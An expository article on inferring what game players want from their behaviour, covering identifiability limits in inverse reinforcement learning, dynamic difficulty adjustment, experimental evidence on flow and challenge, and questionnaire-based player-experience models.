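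*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly how much behaviour leaves unknown about rewards under the usual models of choice. For the Boltzmann model, two kinds of change to a reward leave behaviour unchanged. One gives the player a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back when she leaves, adjusted for the delay. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose player A gets 10 for success on the hard route and nothing for failure, and succeeds 30% of the time, for an average of 3. A player who gets 3 for attempting the route, whether or not she succeeds, will behave exactly as A does until the chance of success changes.

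Neither kind of ambiguity matters while the game stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that if the model of choice is right, the inferred reward ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true reward. But they also prove that this guarantee fails if the transition probabilities change at all, even slightly in a single situation. For any observed behaviour, some of the rewards that explain it are as far apart in the new game as Skalse and Abate's measure of distance allows. A change in how heavily the player discounts the future has the same effect in all but trivial environments. These are worst cases, and an algorithm may well infer a reward that carries over to the new game, but the observer can't count on it.

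### Players who choose badly

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how players turn wants into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, plus a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, bias and error. Their first theorem is that any reward function can fit any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

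Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that looking for the simplest explanation doesn't rule out such a planner, however absurd it seems. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that can produce the behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce an explanation of it. One such explanation is that the person wants nothing and acts from reflex, and another is that she values each action she takes for its own sake. These empty explanations are about as short as any can be. And if the true explanation is that she pursues certain things with some degree of competence, another of about the same length is that she wants the opposite and is incompetent to the same degree.

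The theorems assume a programming language in which a few basic operations are short to write. They also assume an observer who already knows the behaviour perfectly, so more data of that kind would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the true account is longer than the empty ones, but they argue for this without proving it. One reason they give is that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and that changing the order of survey questions can change people's minds about their own values. The result about opposite wants does not depend on that argument.

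It also limits the two-route experiment. Changing the difficulty can distinguish A from B, but it can never distinguish A from a mirror image who hates the treasures, valuing them at −10 and −5, and tends to pick whichever route is worse for her. At first the hard route is worth −3 to her and the easy one −4.5, so she takes the easy one 82% of the time. After the change the hard route is worth −9 to her and the easy one is still worth −4.5, so she switches to the hard route, just as A does.

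Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the data give no reason to dismiss the mirror-image player. People dismiss her because they share what the paper calls normative assumptions, about what it is reasonable to want and how to pursue it sensibly. Developers rely on such assumptions when they treat a death as a failure, and the assumptions can be poor ones, as when the online shooter *ARC Raiders* counted self-defence as aggression.

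### Measuring skill and belief separately

A developer can often learn about skill without changing the level, because a log records results as well as choices. In a hundred visits, A and B each try the hard route about 18 times. A succeeds on five or six of those attempts and B on about 16, which is enough to tell them apart. Rating systems such as Elo and TrueSkill rely on the same kind of evidence. But players supply the least evidence about whatever they avoid. With 18 attempts, the estimate of A's success rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and someone who never tries the hard route leaves no evidence about their skill on it. A compulsory trial of both routes would supply that evidence, but it temporarily takes away the player's choice.

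Errors in the estimate carry over to the inferred preferences. If the developer believed that A's original success rate was 35% instead of 30%, the two equations would give 10.9 and 5.9 instead of 10 and 5, which is tolerable. But Skalse and Abate show that an error in the assumed transition probabilities, which in a game include a player's chances of success, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one, however small the error is. A wrong value of β, by contrast, does not affect the ranking of policies.

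Results also don't show what players believe, which was the difficulty with D. To infer what people want from their choices, a researcher has to assume what they believe, and vice versa. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true odds, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. They also describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues instead assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game they are serving in, and inferred what the servers believed about the effect of aiming in each direction. A developer could do the same with ranked matches, as long as players in those matches are trying to win.

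Another approach is to fix the value of one option in advance. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on people who read serial fiction chapter by chapter. A reader may continue because she enjoys this chapter or because she hopes for better ones later, and her choices alone do not show which. Lee and colleagues separated the two motives by assuming that giving up the series is worth exactly zero. Rawat and Rust warn that this kind of assumption is "far from innocuous", since a wrong value distorts the inferred rewards even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly. The value of quitting could be fixed in the same way for a game, but it depends on what else the player could do that evening.

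### Modelling people's biases

If players err in regular ways, a model can include the errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for imaginary diners walking around a small map. One diner heads for a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. If she had simply wanted doughnuts, she could have gone to a nearer branch. The model allows for temptation by multiplying the value of a reward at delay *t* by 1/(1 + *kt*), so that a reward counts for more when it is close. It also allows for false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed shop is open. The model uses the diner's path to calculate which combinations of preference, belief and susceptibility to temptation are probable.

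In one test the diner ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The model that allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, whereas a model without temptation gave doughnuts as her preference. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them, plus or minus 7 points, judged that she preferred the café. They count this as agreement with the model, but it is also compatible with an even split. The comparison could not show which answer was right, because the diner was fictional and the models were compared only with other people's opinions of her.

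Each bias in a model adds another possible explanation for the same choice, so a more realistic model may leave more explanations possible. But a known bias can also help reveal preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a hole near two rewards. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which does reveal it. Similarly, a beginner's reckless attempts may reveal more about her preferences than an expert's caution, provided the observer knows that the beginner is reckless.

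Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the biases from data. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving through small mazes, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones. Some also made random errors. The researchers scored each inferred reward by the share of the true reward a perfect planner would collect if it followed the inferred one. Assuming an optimal demonstrator gave an average of 67%, and assuming a Boltzmann one gave 80%. Learning the planner gave 90% when the researchers supplied the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, and 86% when they supplied none but started from a near-optimal planner. With neither the true rewards nor that starting point, the score was 3%, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest.

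With an optimal demonstrator, the more flexible learned planner scored about 87%, against 98% for an exact planning method, because its neural network planned only approximately. But the exact method fell to 9% when the same demonstrator made random errors. Shah and colleagues used no human data, and they assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. Some of their tasks had known rewards, and games have something similar in modes such as time trials, where the aim is explicit. A developer could learn a player's habits there and apply that knowledge to free play, though some players will ignore the clock.

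### Choosing the most informative level

In their paper on active player modelling, Togelius and colleagues propose letting the learning algorithm choose which altered levels to show players when a developer can show only a few. The developer trains several models on the data so far, finds the level on which their predictions differ most, and gives it to the next player. For the *Super Mario* levels, they suggest evolving a population of models alongside a population of level settings, where settings score well if the best models make different predictions for them. For *Tomb Raider*, they suggest sending a questionnaire to the kind of player about whom the models' predictions differ.

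The two-route level shows how this would work. Suppose one model assigns a player A's values and another assigns her C's. With a 30% chance of success on the hard route, both predict that she will take the easy route 82% of the time, so the original level can't distinguish between them. At 45%, the first model predicts 50% and the second 79%. At 90%, they predict 1% and 71%. The algorithm would choose the 90% level because the predictions differ most there.

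Once the developer knows roughly what A's values are, the middle setting is better for measuring them precisely. At 90% she almost always does the same thing, so a single visit gives only about a twenty-third as much information about d as it does when she is evenly divided. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves a related result for people who make yes-or-no decisions and have to trade one kind of mistake against another. Their preferences are easier to identify when the right decision is more uncertain, even if they do not decide optimally.

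Togelius and colleagues ran no experiment. They are almost certain that the method would need fewer game sessions, but acknowledge that it would change how researchers work, because they would have to alternate between collecting data and training the model. They also hypothesise that a level from which the model learns a lot will interest the player, since she is probably unsure about it too. They may be right, but an informative level could equally irritate her. The method can also choose only between the explanations in its set of models. If every model is built on the assumption that players know their own odds, no level will reveal D's mistake.

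### When prediction is enough

Many developers would say that they don't need to know why players do things as long as they can predict what players will do, and this is often fair. Skalse and Abate accept that when the purpose is to imitate someone, the inferred preferences need not be the true ones. Rawat and Rust cite Google Maps, where researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

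Some predictions about altered games are also safe. Rawat and Rust cite work from 2021 and 2026 showing that certain questions have the same answer under every reward that fits the data. For example, if the developer gave players a bonus worth 1 to them just for entering the hard route, d would drop to 0.5 for all four players in the table. They would each take the easy route 62% of the time, and the developer could predict this without knowing which player was which.

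The reply fails when a change affects the players' odds, as the change in the original experiment did. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 robotics example in which a method that imitated a simulated four-legged ant failed completely when researchers disabled two of the ant's legs. A method designed to separate the reward from how the body works found a new way to crawl.

It also fails when someone takes the inferred reward out of the model and pursues it by other means. Shah and colleagues tested how well their methods predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves after the maze walls had shifted. The version without a sensible starting point predicted best, at 72%, but a perfect planner using its inferred reward achieved only 3% of the maximum true reward. The exact method predicted 26% of moves, and a perfect planner using its reward achieved 98%. Ties between equally good moves lower the accuracy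 figures, so the 26% understates how well the exact method predicted. Still, the results show that good predictions on new levels do not guarantee a good reward, because errors in the reward and the planner can cancel out. RLHF also uses the inferred reward in a different system.

Finally, predicting what a player will do does not establish what would be good for them. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day and wishes she could stop. A model could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what she values. The two-route level has the same problem, with lower stakes. Making the hard route easier would raise A's average value per visit from 4.2 to 9 and do nothing for B. A developer deciding whether the work was worthwhile would need to know which of them was more typical of the audience, but the existing logs would show 82% for both.

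## Do players want a challenge matched to their skill?

Most DDA systems are built on the assumption that players want a challenge matched to their skill. If that assumption is wrong, measuring skill more accurately won't help, because it will only make the system better at delivering a challenge players don't want.

### Flow and the inverted U

The assumption comes mostly from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who used "flow" to mean complete absorption in an activity. He interrupted people during their day to ask how they felt, and they reported high enjoyment during challenging tasks. According to flow theory, the most important condition for flow is a balance between a task's difficulty and the person's skill. The theory predicts that enjoyment rises with difficulty to a peak and then falls, a curve often called an inverted U. Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023), in *Difficulty-skill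 balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, note that people have applied the model to job design, teaching and sports coaching, as well as to DDA and matchmaking.

The theory is vague about what level of challenge people enjoy most. Csikszentmihalyi and a co-author once placed enjoyable experiences near a "50/50 balance", but Cutting and colleagues point out that this could refer to how often people succeed or to what they think their odds are. *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments* (Lomas, Patel and colleagues, 2013) cites two predictions by other researchers, one of a 50% chance of success and one of 25 to 40%. It also cites a study of online chess, co-written by Csikszentmihalyi, in which players most enjoyed facing opponents rated 262 points above them, whom they could expect to beat about one time in five. A designer could therefore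 cite the theory in support of quite different games.

Much of the evidence is also partly circular. Cutting and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis of 28 studies, all of which measured difficulty, skill or balance by asking participants. "Too hard" already means harder than one would like, so people who call a game too hard will tend to say they enjoyed it less. To test the theory, a researcher has to set the difficulty relative to each player's skill and measure enjoyment separately. Cutting and colleagues knew of only five earlier studies that had done this, and the results conflicted.

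### Three ways to build in the assumption

Hunicke and Chapman drew flow as a channel on a graph of challenge against skill, and they designed Hamlet to keep the player inside it. In a shooter, the player repeats a loop of searching, picking things up and fighting. When Hamlet forecasts a shortage, it tries to break the loop before the player gets stuck in it. It can change enemies that are already attacking, which works at once but may look odd if a good marksman suddenly starts missing. It can also change enemies that have yet to appear, which is easier to hide but has a less certain effect and may need correcting later.

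Hunicke and Chapman also planned to give each intervention a cost, based on how often the player had died, how far she had got and how often the system had already helped. The costs were meant to keep the help from becoming repetitive or obvious. Hunicke and Chapman set the desired health levels by hand, and the software had no measure of whether players liked them, so the costs would not have corrected those levels.

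Racing games often use a simpler catch-up rule, known as rubber-banding. The computer's cars speed up when the player is ahead and slow down when she is behind, or, as in the *Mario Kart* series, drivers at the back receive more powerful items. Suppose the rivals' top speed changes by 1% for every 20 metres between them and the player, up to a limit of 10%. The rivals are then 5% faster than normal when she leads by 100 metres and 5% slower when she trails by 100 metres. The rule uses the gap in place of a separate estimate of skill. It is based on the assumption that players want a close race, so a player who would love to win by half a lap will find it hard to do so, because driving better mostly makes her rivals faster.

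Some evidence suggests that people like close contests. Abuhamdeh, Csikszentmihalyi and Jalal (2015), in *Enjoying the possibility of defeat*, varied how close the scores were in a competitive video game. Players enjoyed the game more when the outcome was more uncertain, which the researchers attributed to suspense. Players felt most competent when they won by a wide margin, but they enjoyed those games less than closer ones. This supports catch-up rules better than it supports flow theory, because a race can be close even when the players' skills are unequal, as when a strong enough catch-up rule produces a tight finish between an expert and a beginner.

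### An opponent that aims for a chosen score

Cutting and colleagues built an opponent that could aim for a particular result against a player of any ability. In their two-player board game, *Explorers vs Owls*, pieces move in straight lines across a grid of hexagonal tiles and collect one to three coins from each tile they land on. Each tile turns to lava when a piece leaves it, so the board shrinks until nobody can move. The player with more coins wins. There is no luck after the initial layout, so the result depends on tactics.

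The opponent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tests possible moves by simulating the rest of the game many times, trying the most promising moves most often. Normally the program scores each simulated win 1 and each loss 0, and picks the move with the best record. Cutting and colleagues instead scored each simulated game by how close its final margin came to a target. If the target is for the human to win by 15 coins, the program gives a high score to a simulation in which she wins by 14 and a low score to one in which the computer wins. The program ran about 7,500 simulations per move, so it could keep correcting its play as the game went on.

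The researchers recruited paid participants online and assigned them to an easy, balanced or hard version of the game. After excluding people with slow computers and a few others, they had 311 players. Everyone played a short tutorial and two full games of two or three minutes each, then answered seven questions about enjoyment. They then learned that they had earned their payment and could stop or play again.

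| | Easy | Balanced | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 | 109 | 102 |
| Target margin (player's coins minus opponent's) | +15 | 0 | −15 |
| Median margin achieved | +18 | −1 | −15 |
| Players who won | 100% | 12.8% | 5.9% |
| Mean enjoyment (out of 49) | 39.3 | 38.2 | 37.5 |
| Chose to play again | 20% | 29% | 30% |

The opponent worked as designed but made little difference to players. Cutting and colleagues had preregistered the prediction that enjoyment and the share of people playing again would both differ between the groups, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.277 and p = 0.183, respectively). The balanced group did not score highest on either measure. The easy group reported slightly more enjoyment than the others but was the least likely to continue. All three groups reported similar control over the game (p = 0.230), so players probably did not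 notice the manipulation, or did not mind it.

This is good evidence against a large benefit from balance. A game that 94% of players lost was about as enjoyable as one that every player won. A smaller effect is still possible, because groups of about 100 give imprecise percentages. The share of players who played again differed by ten percentage points between the easy and hard groups, with a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 22 points.

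The "balanced" version produced nearly equal scores but not an even chance of winning. The median player in that group lost by a single coin, and 63% of the group lost. Cutting and colleagues acknowledge that the best margin could be one they did not test, including one outside the range of their three versions.

The paper also reports a weak link between winning and playing again, and says this broadly fits a preference for easier games. That is hard to reconcile with the table, since everyone in the easy group won, yet that group had the fewest people who continued. Winners could be more likely to play again overall only if the few winners in the other two groups were unusually keen to continue.

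One objection to the study is that flow theory concerns perceived balance, which may differ from the balance of the scores. Deterding and Cutting (2023), in *Objective difficulty-skill balance impacts perceived balance but not behaviour*, tested this with 309 people who each played five matches of a similar game against an opponent that aimed to win, draw or lose. Players perceived the drawing opponent as the most balanced, but balance had no effect on their behaviour, and not all measures of a good experience followed an inverted U. Deterding and Cutting also concluded that flow theory and self-determination theory were too loosely specified to test severely.

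### Easier games and longer play

Lomas and colleagues also expected an inverted U. They used *Battleship Numberline*, an online maths game in which players sink ships by estimating where numbers fall on a line. In their first experiment, they randomly varied target size across 10,478 sessions. Players hit the smallest targets 29% of the time and the largest 63%. With the largest targets, they made an average of 17.0 attempts and played for 72 seconds before stopping, compared with 12.6 attempts and 61 seconds with the smallest.

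The researchers thought the game might not have been easy enough to show whether players lose interest when a game is too easy. In a second experiment, with almost 70,000 sessions, they added targets that covered up to 40% of the line, which they had expected to be trivially easy. They also varied the time limit from 2 to 30 seconds and changed the sets of numbers. Players still stayed longer as the game got easier, and the researchers found no point at which ease put them off. But they had little data on success rates above 90%, so players might leave sooner above that level.

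Players stayed longer with a set of 45 fractions than with a set of six that was about equally hard, so variety mattered separately from difficulty. This matters for DDA because players who seem to want a harder game may want a less repetitive one. Difficulty and variety often increase together in ordinary games, where a harder level may bring new enemies or a new layout.

Among 1,392 people who played more than 30 rounds with decimals, those with large, easy targets improved more slowly than those with small ones. A teacher who wanted faster learning would therefore choose a different setting from a developer who wanted longer sessions. Children might say they enjoyed some other setting most, since the experiments measured how long they played but not how much they enjoyed it.

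In *Is difficulty overrated?* (2017), a later study of 10,472 sessions of an online educational game, researchers assigned some players a difficulty at random and let others choose. Players who were assigned a difficulty found the easiest games most motivating, while those who chose found moderately difficult games most motivating. In two further experiments, a moderate amount of novelty worked better than a lot or a little, and the suspense of close games helped.

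Choosing a challenge may make it more attractive, but the players who chose moderate difficulty may have been more confident or more interested to begin with than those who chose the easiest level. Randomly assigning difficulty removes that difference between players, but it also removes the choice. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could ask all players to choose a difficulty and then give only some of them the level they chose.

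### Where the inverted U does appear

Some studies find that people prefer a middle level of difficulty. In *Operationalising and Evaluating Sub-Optimal and Optimal Play Experiences through Challenge-Skill Manipulation* (2016), Klarkowski, Johnson and colleagues had 45 people play three versions of the zombie shooter *Left 4 Dead 2*, each for ten minutes. The easy version had no zombies, so players only collected petrol cans. The middle version used the game's own dynamic difficulty adjustment. In the hard version, ordinary zombies had twenty times their usual health and did ten times the damage. On a scale from 1 to 7, players rated their interest and enjoyment at 3.5 for the easy version, 5.5 for the middle one and 5.0 for the hard one.

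The easy version's low score mainly shows that players found the game dull without zombies. In an earlier experiment, the easy version had some enemies, and the researchers found no significant difference in flow between it and the balanced version. They then removed the enemies. Some participants livened up the empty level by racing against the clock or juggling the cans. The comparison between the balanced and hard versions is more informative, but everyone played the hard version last, so tiredness or practice may have affected the result. Klarkowski and colleagues assumed without checking that the game's DDA had matched the challenge to each player's skill. Their volunteers also rated their own experience with games at 6.1 out of 7, so less experienced players might well have preferred something easier.

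In *Leveling up fun*, Brändle, Wu and Schulz (2025) analysed far more data, from three games whose players build levels for one another. They used 376,341 votes on levels of the puzzle game *Robozzle*, 614,770 awards for tracks in the racing game *Trackmania* and 795,313 votes on levels in *Super Mario Maker*. In all three games, levels of intermediate difficulty generally did best.

The three datasets are not equally convincing. In *Robozzle* the players rated the difficulty themselves, and Brändle and colleagues recognise that people may call a level moderately hard because they liked it. In *Trackmania* the creator of each track chose its difficulty category, which avoids that problem. But the measure of enjoyment was the total number of awards per track, so intermediate tracks could have received more awards just because more people drove them.

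The *Super Mario Maker* data are better on both counts. The researchers used more than 32 million attempts to measure difficulty as the share of players who failed to finish a level. They measured enjoyment as the share of players attempting a level who gave it a star. Players liked the easiest levels more than slightly harder ones, and a more complicated curve fitted the data better than a simple inverted U.

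Brändle and colleagues proposed two explanations. The first is that players prefer levels that are as hard as they expect. Creators label their levels by difficulty, and players gave the most stars to levels whose label matched their actual difficulty. The second is that people enjoy succeeding. The game data could not separate the effect of success from that of difficulty, so the researchers tested both explanations in simpler experiments.

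In one of these, 98 people guessed which number a machine would produce next. Some machines produced nearly the same number every time, and others were close to random. Participants could move on after three guesses, and their pay did not depend on how well or how long they played. Brändle and colleagues suspected that people stay for as long as they are learning, so they simulated a learner that keeps revising its estimate of a machine's average. If *P* is the learner's current uncertainty about the average, measured as a variance, and σ² is the variance of the machine's numbers, the typical size of the next revision is

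*P* / √(*P* + σ²).

The uncertainty *P* shrinks with each number the learner sees. Suppose it starts at 10 and the learner leaves once the typical revision falls below 0.5. The learner then makes only one guess at a machine with a variance of 0.1, because a single number removes almost all the uncertainty. The learner makes five guesses at a variance of 10 and ten at a variance of 100, but leaves at once at a variance of 1,000, because each number would change the estimate too little. The number of guesses therefore follows an inverted U as variance rises, even though the learner doesn't like difficulty for its own sake.

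Participants also stayed longest with a machine in the middle of the range, although it was fairly predictable, with a variance of 1. This is consistent with the theory if people started out less uncertain than the simulated learner, because lower initial uncertainty moves the peak towards more predictable machines. Participants also stayed longer when a machine was about as unpredictable as they expected from the earlier ones.

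In the other experiment, 44 people uncovered numbers on grids that varied in how predictable they were. Here too, people stayed longest with fairly predictable grids, but the evidence that they left sooner beyond that peak comes from a single setting. They also uncovered more tiles on grids with higher numbers, even though the points earned them nothing, which fits the idea that people enjoy success.

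### Why the results differ

Brändle and colleagues use learning progress to explain the conflict with the board-game experiment. If people enjoy getting better at something, they will prefer moderate difficulty when it helps them improve, and the preference should disappear when they cannot improve. In the experiment by Cutting and colleagues, the opponent adapted, so the median change in a player's margin between the first and last game was one coin or less. Brändle and colleagues write that the experiment deliberately suppressed learning progress, and they count its result as support for their theory. Cutting and colleagues treat the suppression as a consequence of holding the margin steady, and offer it only as one possible reason for finding no effect.

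The explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it directly. Cutting and colleagues had no group whose scores could rise with practice, and Brändle and colleagues simulated learning progress without measuring it in players. Players may also have learned even when the margin stayed steady. If the opponent improved at the same rate, a player could have become much better at trapping the owls without her progress showing in the score.

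If the explanation is right, it is a problem for DDA, because a system that keeps results constant removes the most obvious sign that a player is improving. Under a strong catch-up rule, a driver who has practised for a month still wins by a few metres, so scores don't show the smooth rise that Crawford recommended. Cutting and colleagues suggest using their opponent to deliberately produce different rates of improvement, which would test the idea properly.

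Differences between the players probably account for some of the conflict too. Chess players and people who download homemade *Trackmania* tracks have chosen a difficult hobby, while Cutting and colleagues paid members of the public to try an unfamiliar game. In *Super Mario Maker*, people also choose which levels to attempt, so the votes on very hard levels come largely from people who were willing to try them. This probably makes those levels look more popular than they would be if players were assigned to them at random. A level that half of players finish may also be trivial for one person and hopeless for another, so the votes do not show that individuals like a challenge matched to their own skill.

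The sessions in the experiments were also short. People played *Explorers vs Owls* for about seven minutes, and Cutting and colleagues suggest that its novelty may have kept enjoyment high in all three groups. Playing five matches instead of two did not produce the predicted effect, but people may play a commercial game for months. In the first *Battleship Numberline* experiment, sessions averaged about a minute and took place mostly during school hours. A child might well play an easy game for ten seconds longer in one session but be bored with it by the end of the week.

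Difficulty also means different things in different studies. *Battleship Numberline* cannot be won or lost, even by a player who misses two thirds of the targets, whereas a chess player who is one move too slow may lose the whole game. Lomas and colleagues suggest that their players did not seek out a challenge partly because the game had no winner and so could not be close.

Moderate difficulty is therefore a sensible starting point for people who have chosen a game and can see themselves improving. The evidence is much weaker for keeping every player at the same level of challenge, as most DDA systems do.

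### When the objective is only a guess

In reward learning terms, a rule such as "keep health near half" or "aim for a draw" is a hand-written reward function. The opponent in *Explorers vs Owls* achieved median results within three coins of its target, on a scale from −81 to 81. A developer who looked only at those results would conclude that the system worked, but it made no clear difference to enjoyment.

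In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that an AI system whose written reward may be wrong should treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted, not as a definitive statement. They imagined a robot whose designer rewards it for reaching a target and for keeping to dirt paths instead of grass. The designer has never thought about lava, because there was none in the places where she tested the robot. A robot that took the written reward literally would have no reason to avoid lava and might drive through it.

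The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability that a designer writes a particular reward is proportional to exp(βV), where V is how good the resulting behaviour would be in the test environment by her true standards. The robot uses this assumption to infer which true rewards could have led her to write the one she did. Some of these penalise lava and some do not, because the difference never mattered during testing. The robot then plans cautiously and goes round the lava.

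A DDA target could be interpreted the same way. Suppose a designer sets the target at half health after watching beginners play the first level. She may have chosen it because it kept them in suspense, got them to the end or stopped them from giving up. All three aims would lead to the same target for those beginners, but they have different implications for an expert replaying the game with the weakest pistol. A system that accounted for all three would have a reason not to leave health packs in the expert's path.

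But inverse reward design recovers what the designer wanted, and a designer can be wrong about what players want. If she believes that everyone enjoys a close race, the method will infer that she wants close races. Correcting her belief takes evidence from players, which a developer could collect by giving randomly chosen players different targets and asking how much they enjoyed the game, much as Cutting and colleagues did. This would also measure enjoyment separately from return visits and spending, which a developer may have other reasons to pursue. Researchers have built prototypes that adjust a game using players' reports or signs of emotion, but Cutting and colleagues knew of no commercial DDA system that used anything other than behaviour and results.

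## Is asking players more reliable than watching them?

The direct way to find out whether someone enjoyed a game is to ask, but the answer depends partly on the form of the question. *The experience-driven perspective*, by Shaker, Togelius and Yannakakis, distinguishes three forms: a rating ("how frustrating was that level, from 1 to 5?"), a label ("was it frustrating or not?") and a comparison ("was it more frustrating than the last one?"). Comparisons became the usual choice in a series of experiments with *Super Mario* levels, and developers of language models also rely on them.

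### Two levels and a questionnaire

In *Modeling Player Experience in Super Mario Bros*, Pedersen, Togelius and Yannakakis used *Infinite Mario Bros*, which is a free clone of Nintendo's platform game and generates its own levels. They varied the number of gaps Mario has to jump, the average width of the gaps, how evenly they are spread, and whether the level changes direction partway through. Each feature had a low and a high setting, which gave 16 versions. They kept most other features the same, including the number of coins (15) and enemies (three) per level.

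Each volunteer played two versions over the internet, then played the same two in the opposite order. After each pair, players filled in a questionnaire on which game had been more fun, with four possible answers: the first, the second, both equally, or neither. This format is called a four-alternative forced choice. They compared the games' challenge and frustration in the same way. The first 120 players supplied 240 comparisons, enough to cover every possible pair of versions twice.

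Meanwhile the software logged how each person played, including the time spent standing still, the coins collected and the causes of death. The researchers wanted a function that would turn the log of each game into a number and give the larger number to whichever of two games the player had called more fun. The players' reports gave only the order of the two numbers, not their values.

Their first function was a single artificial neuron, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. For frustration it used four measurements, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights were 3.27 for time spent standing still, −1.85 for the share of playing time that fell in the last life, −1.00 for the difficulty of the jumps and 0.23 for the share of deaths caused by gaps. In an invented example, a player plays two games that differ only in the first two measurements. She scores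 0.4 for standing still and 0.3 for the last life in the first game, which together contribute 0.75 to the total, and 0.1 and 0.6 in the second, which contribute −0.78. The neuron therefore predicts that she found the first game more frustrating.

The researchers found the weights by artificial evolution. The program starts with random sets of weights, checks how well each reproduces the players' choices, copies and alters the better sets, and repeats the process. Pedersen and colleagues thought they couldn't use the standard training method for neural networks, because it needs a target output for every example and a comparison doesn't supply one.

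### How well the models predicted the answers

Three more studies followed. Pedersen, Togelius and Yannakakis (2010), in *Modeling player experience for content creation*, replaced the single neuron with networks of several layers. Shaker, Yannakakis and Togelius (2010), in *Towards Automatic Personalized Content Generation for Platform Games*, collected more data on similar levels. Their 2013 paper, *Crowd-Sourcing the Aesthetics of Platform Games*, used 40 new levels about a third as long as the old ones. These varied in the number and width of gaps, the number and placement of enemies, and the number of power-ups and boxes. Its questionnaire asked about "engagement" instead of fun. Engagement here means a feeling that players reported, not how long they kept playing.

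| Study | Comparisons collected | Fun or engagement | Challenge | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedersen and colleagues, single neuron | 240 | 69% | 78% | 89% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, larger networks | 240 | 74% | 79% | 91% |
| Shaker and colleagues, 327 players | 654 | 70% | 75% | 89% |
| Shaker and colleagues, 780 players | 780 | 74% | 79% | 83% |

The percentages show how often a model picked the same game as the player, on comparisons it had not trained on. Guessing would be right half the time. Frustration was the easiest to predict in every study, and fun or engagement the hardest. Developers can nearly infer frustration from a log of play, because people get frustrated when they fail and the software records failures. Once a developer has such a model, asking players about frustration adds fairly little information, while asking them about fun adds much more.

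In the first study, Pedersen and colleagues found that fun correlated with running, killing enemies and hitting coin blocks, while almost none of the measurements that correlated with challenge also correlated with fun. Based on the logs alone, they suggested that players might enjoy easy levels. But when players gave clear answers about both fun and challenge, they called the same game more fun and more challenging about two times in three.

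The accuracy figures exclude every comparison in which the player answered "both" or "neither". In the first study, only 161 of the 240 comparisons produced a clear preference for fun, so the single neuron matched a stated preference in about 111 cases, fewer than half of those collected. The larger 2010 study dropped 196 of its 654 comparisons on fun. Those answers may be useful evidence that the difference between the levels didn't matter to the player, but the models predict a preference for every pair.

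The 2013 study also reports 84% accuracy for engagement, from a model that counted short sequences of actions such as running and then jumping. This figure is probably too high. The model scored 67% before Shaker and colleagues added the level settings to its inputs, and the same addition changed the scores of the other six engagement models by about five points at most. The researchers also tried 30 network layouts for every model and reported the best.

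They then tested the 2010 models on the 2013 data and vice versa, and accuracy fell to between 41% and 67%. The drop shows that the models had learned a good deal that was specific to one experiment. It doesn't show that players' answers were unreliable, because the levels and one of the questions had changed.

### Ratings against comparisons

Most researchers who question users still ask for ratings. *Ratings are overrated!* (Yannakakis and Martínez, 2015) looked at the papers accepted the year before by the leading conference on human-computer interaction. Most used some quantitative assessment, and over 80% of those relied on rating questionnaires.

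Yannakakis and Martínez object that one person's "4" may mean more than another's "5". The steps on a scale may also be unequal. Some people avoid the ends, so moving from 4 to 5 can take a bigger change in feeling than moving from 3 to 4. Averaging the ratings treats every step as the same size.

Suppose three players rate levels X and Y from 1 to 5. Two of them give X a 4 and Y a 3, and the third gives X a 1 and Y a 5. Y has the higher average, 3.7 against 3.0, although two of the three players preferred X. The average could still be the better guide if the third player really hated X. But he may just tend to use the ends of the scale, and we can't tell which is true from these ratings.

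Yannakakis and Hallam, in *Rating vs. Preference*, directly compared asking players to rate games with asking which game they preferred. In their first experiment, 76 children aged 8 to 10 played versions of *Bug-Smasher*, a physical game on a floor of interactive tiles, for 90 seconds each. The children rated each game on a picture of a thermometer, then said which game in each pair had been more fun. When a child rated the two games differently, the higher-rated game was nearly always the one the child chose. The reported correlation of 0.857 corresponds to agreement in 65 of 70 pairs, although the paper elsewhere gives an inconsistent mismatch rate of 16.6%.

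The children also played each pair of games in both orders, so the researchers could check whether the order affected their answers. The children tended to rate the second game higher, and this effect was statistically significant. Their choices also leaned towards the second game, but not significantly. When the order was reversed, 48% of the results from ratings reversed too, which is about what chance would produce, compared with 34% of the results from choices.

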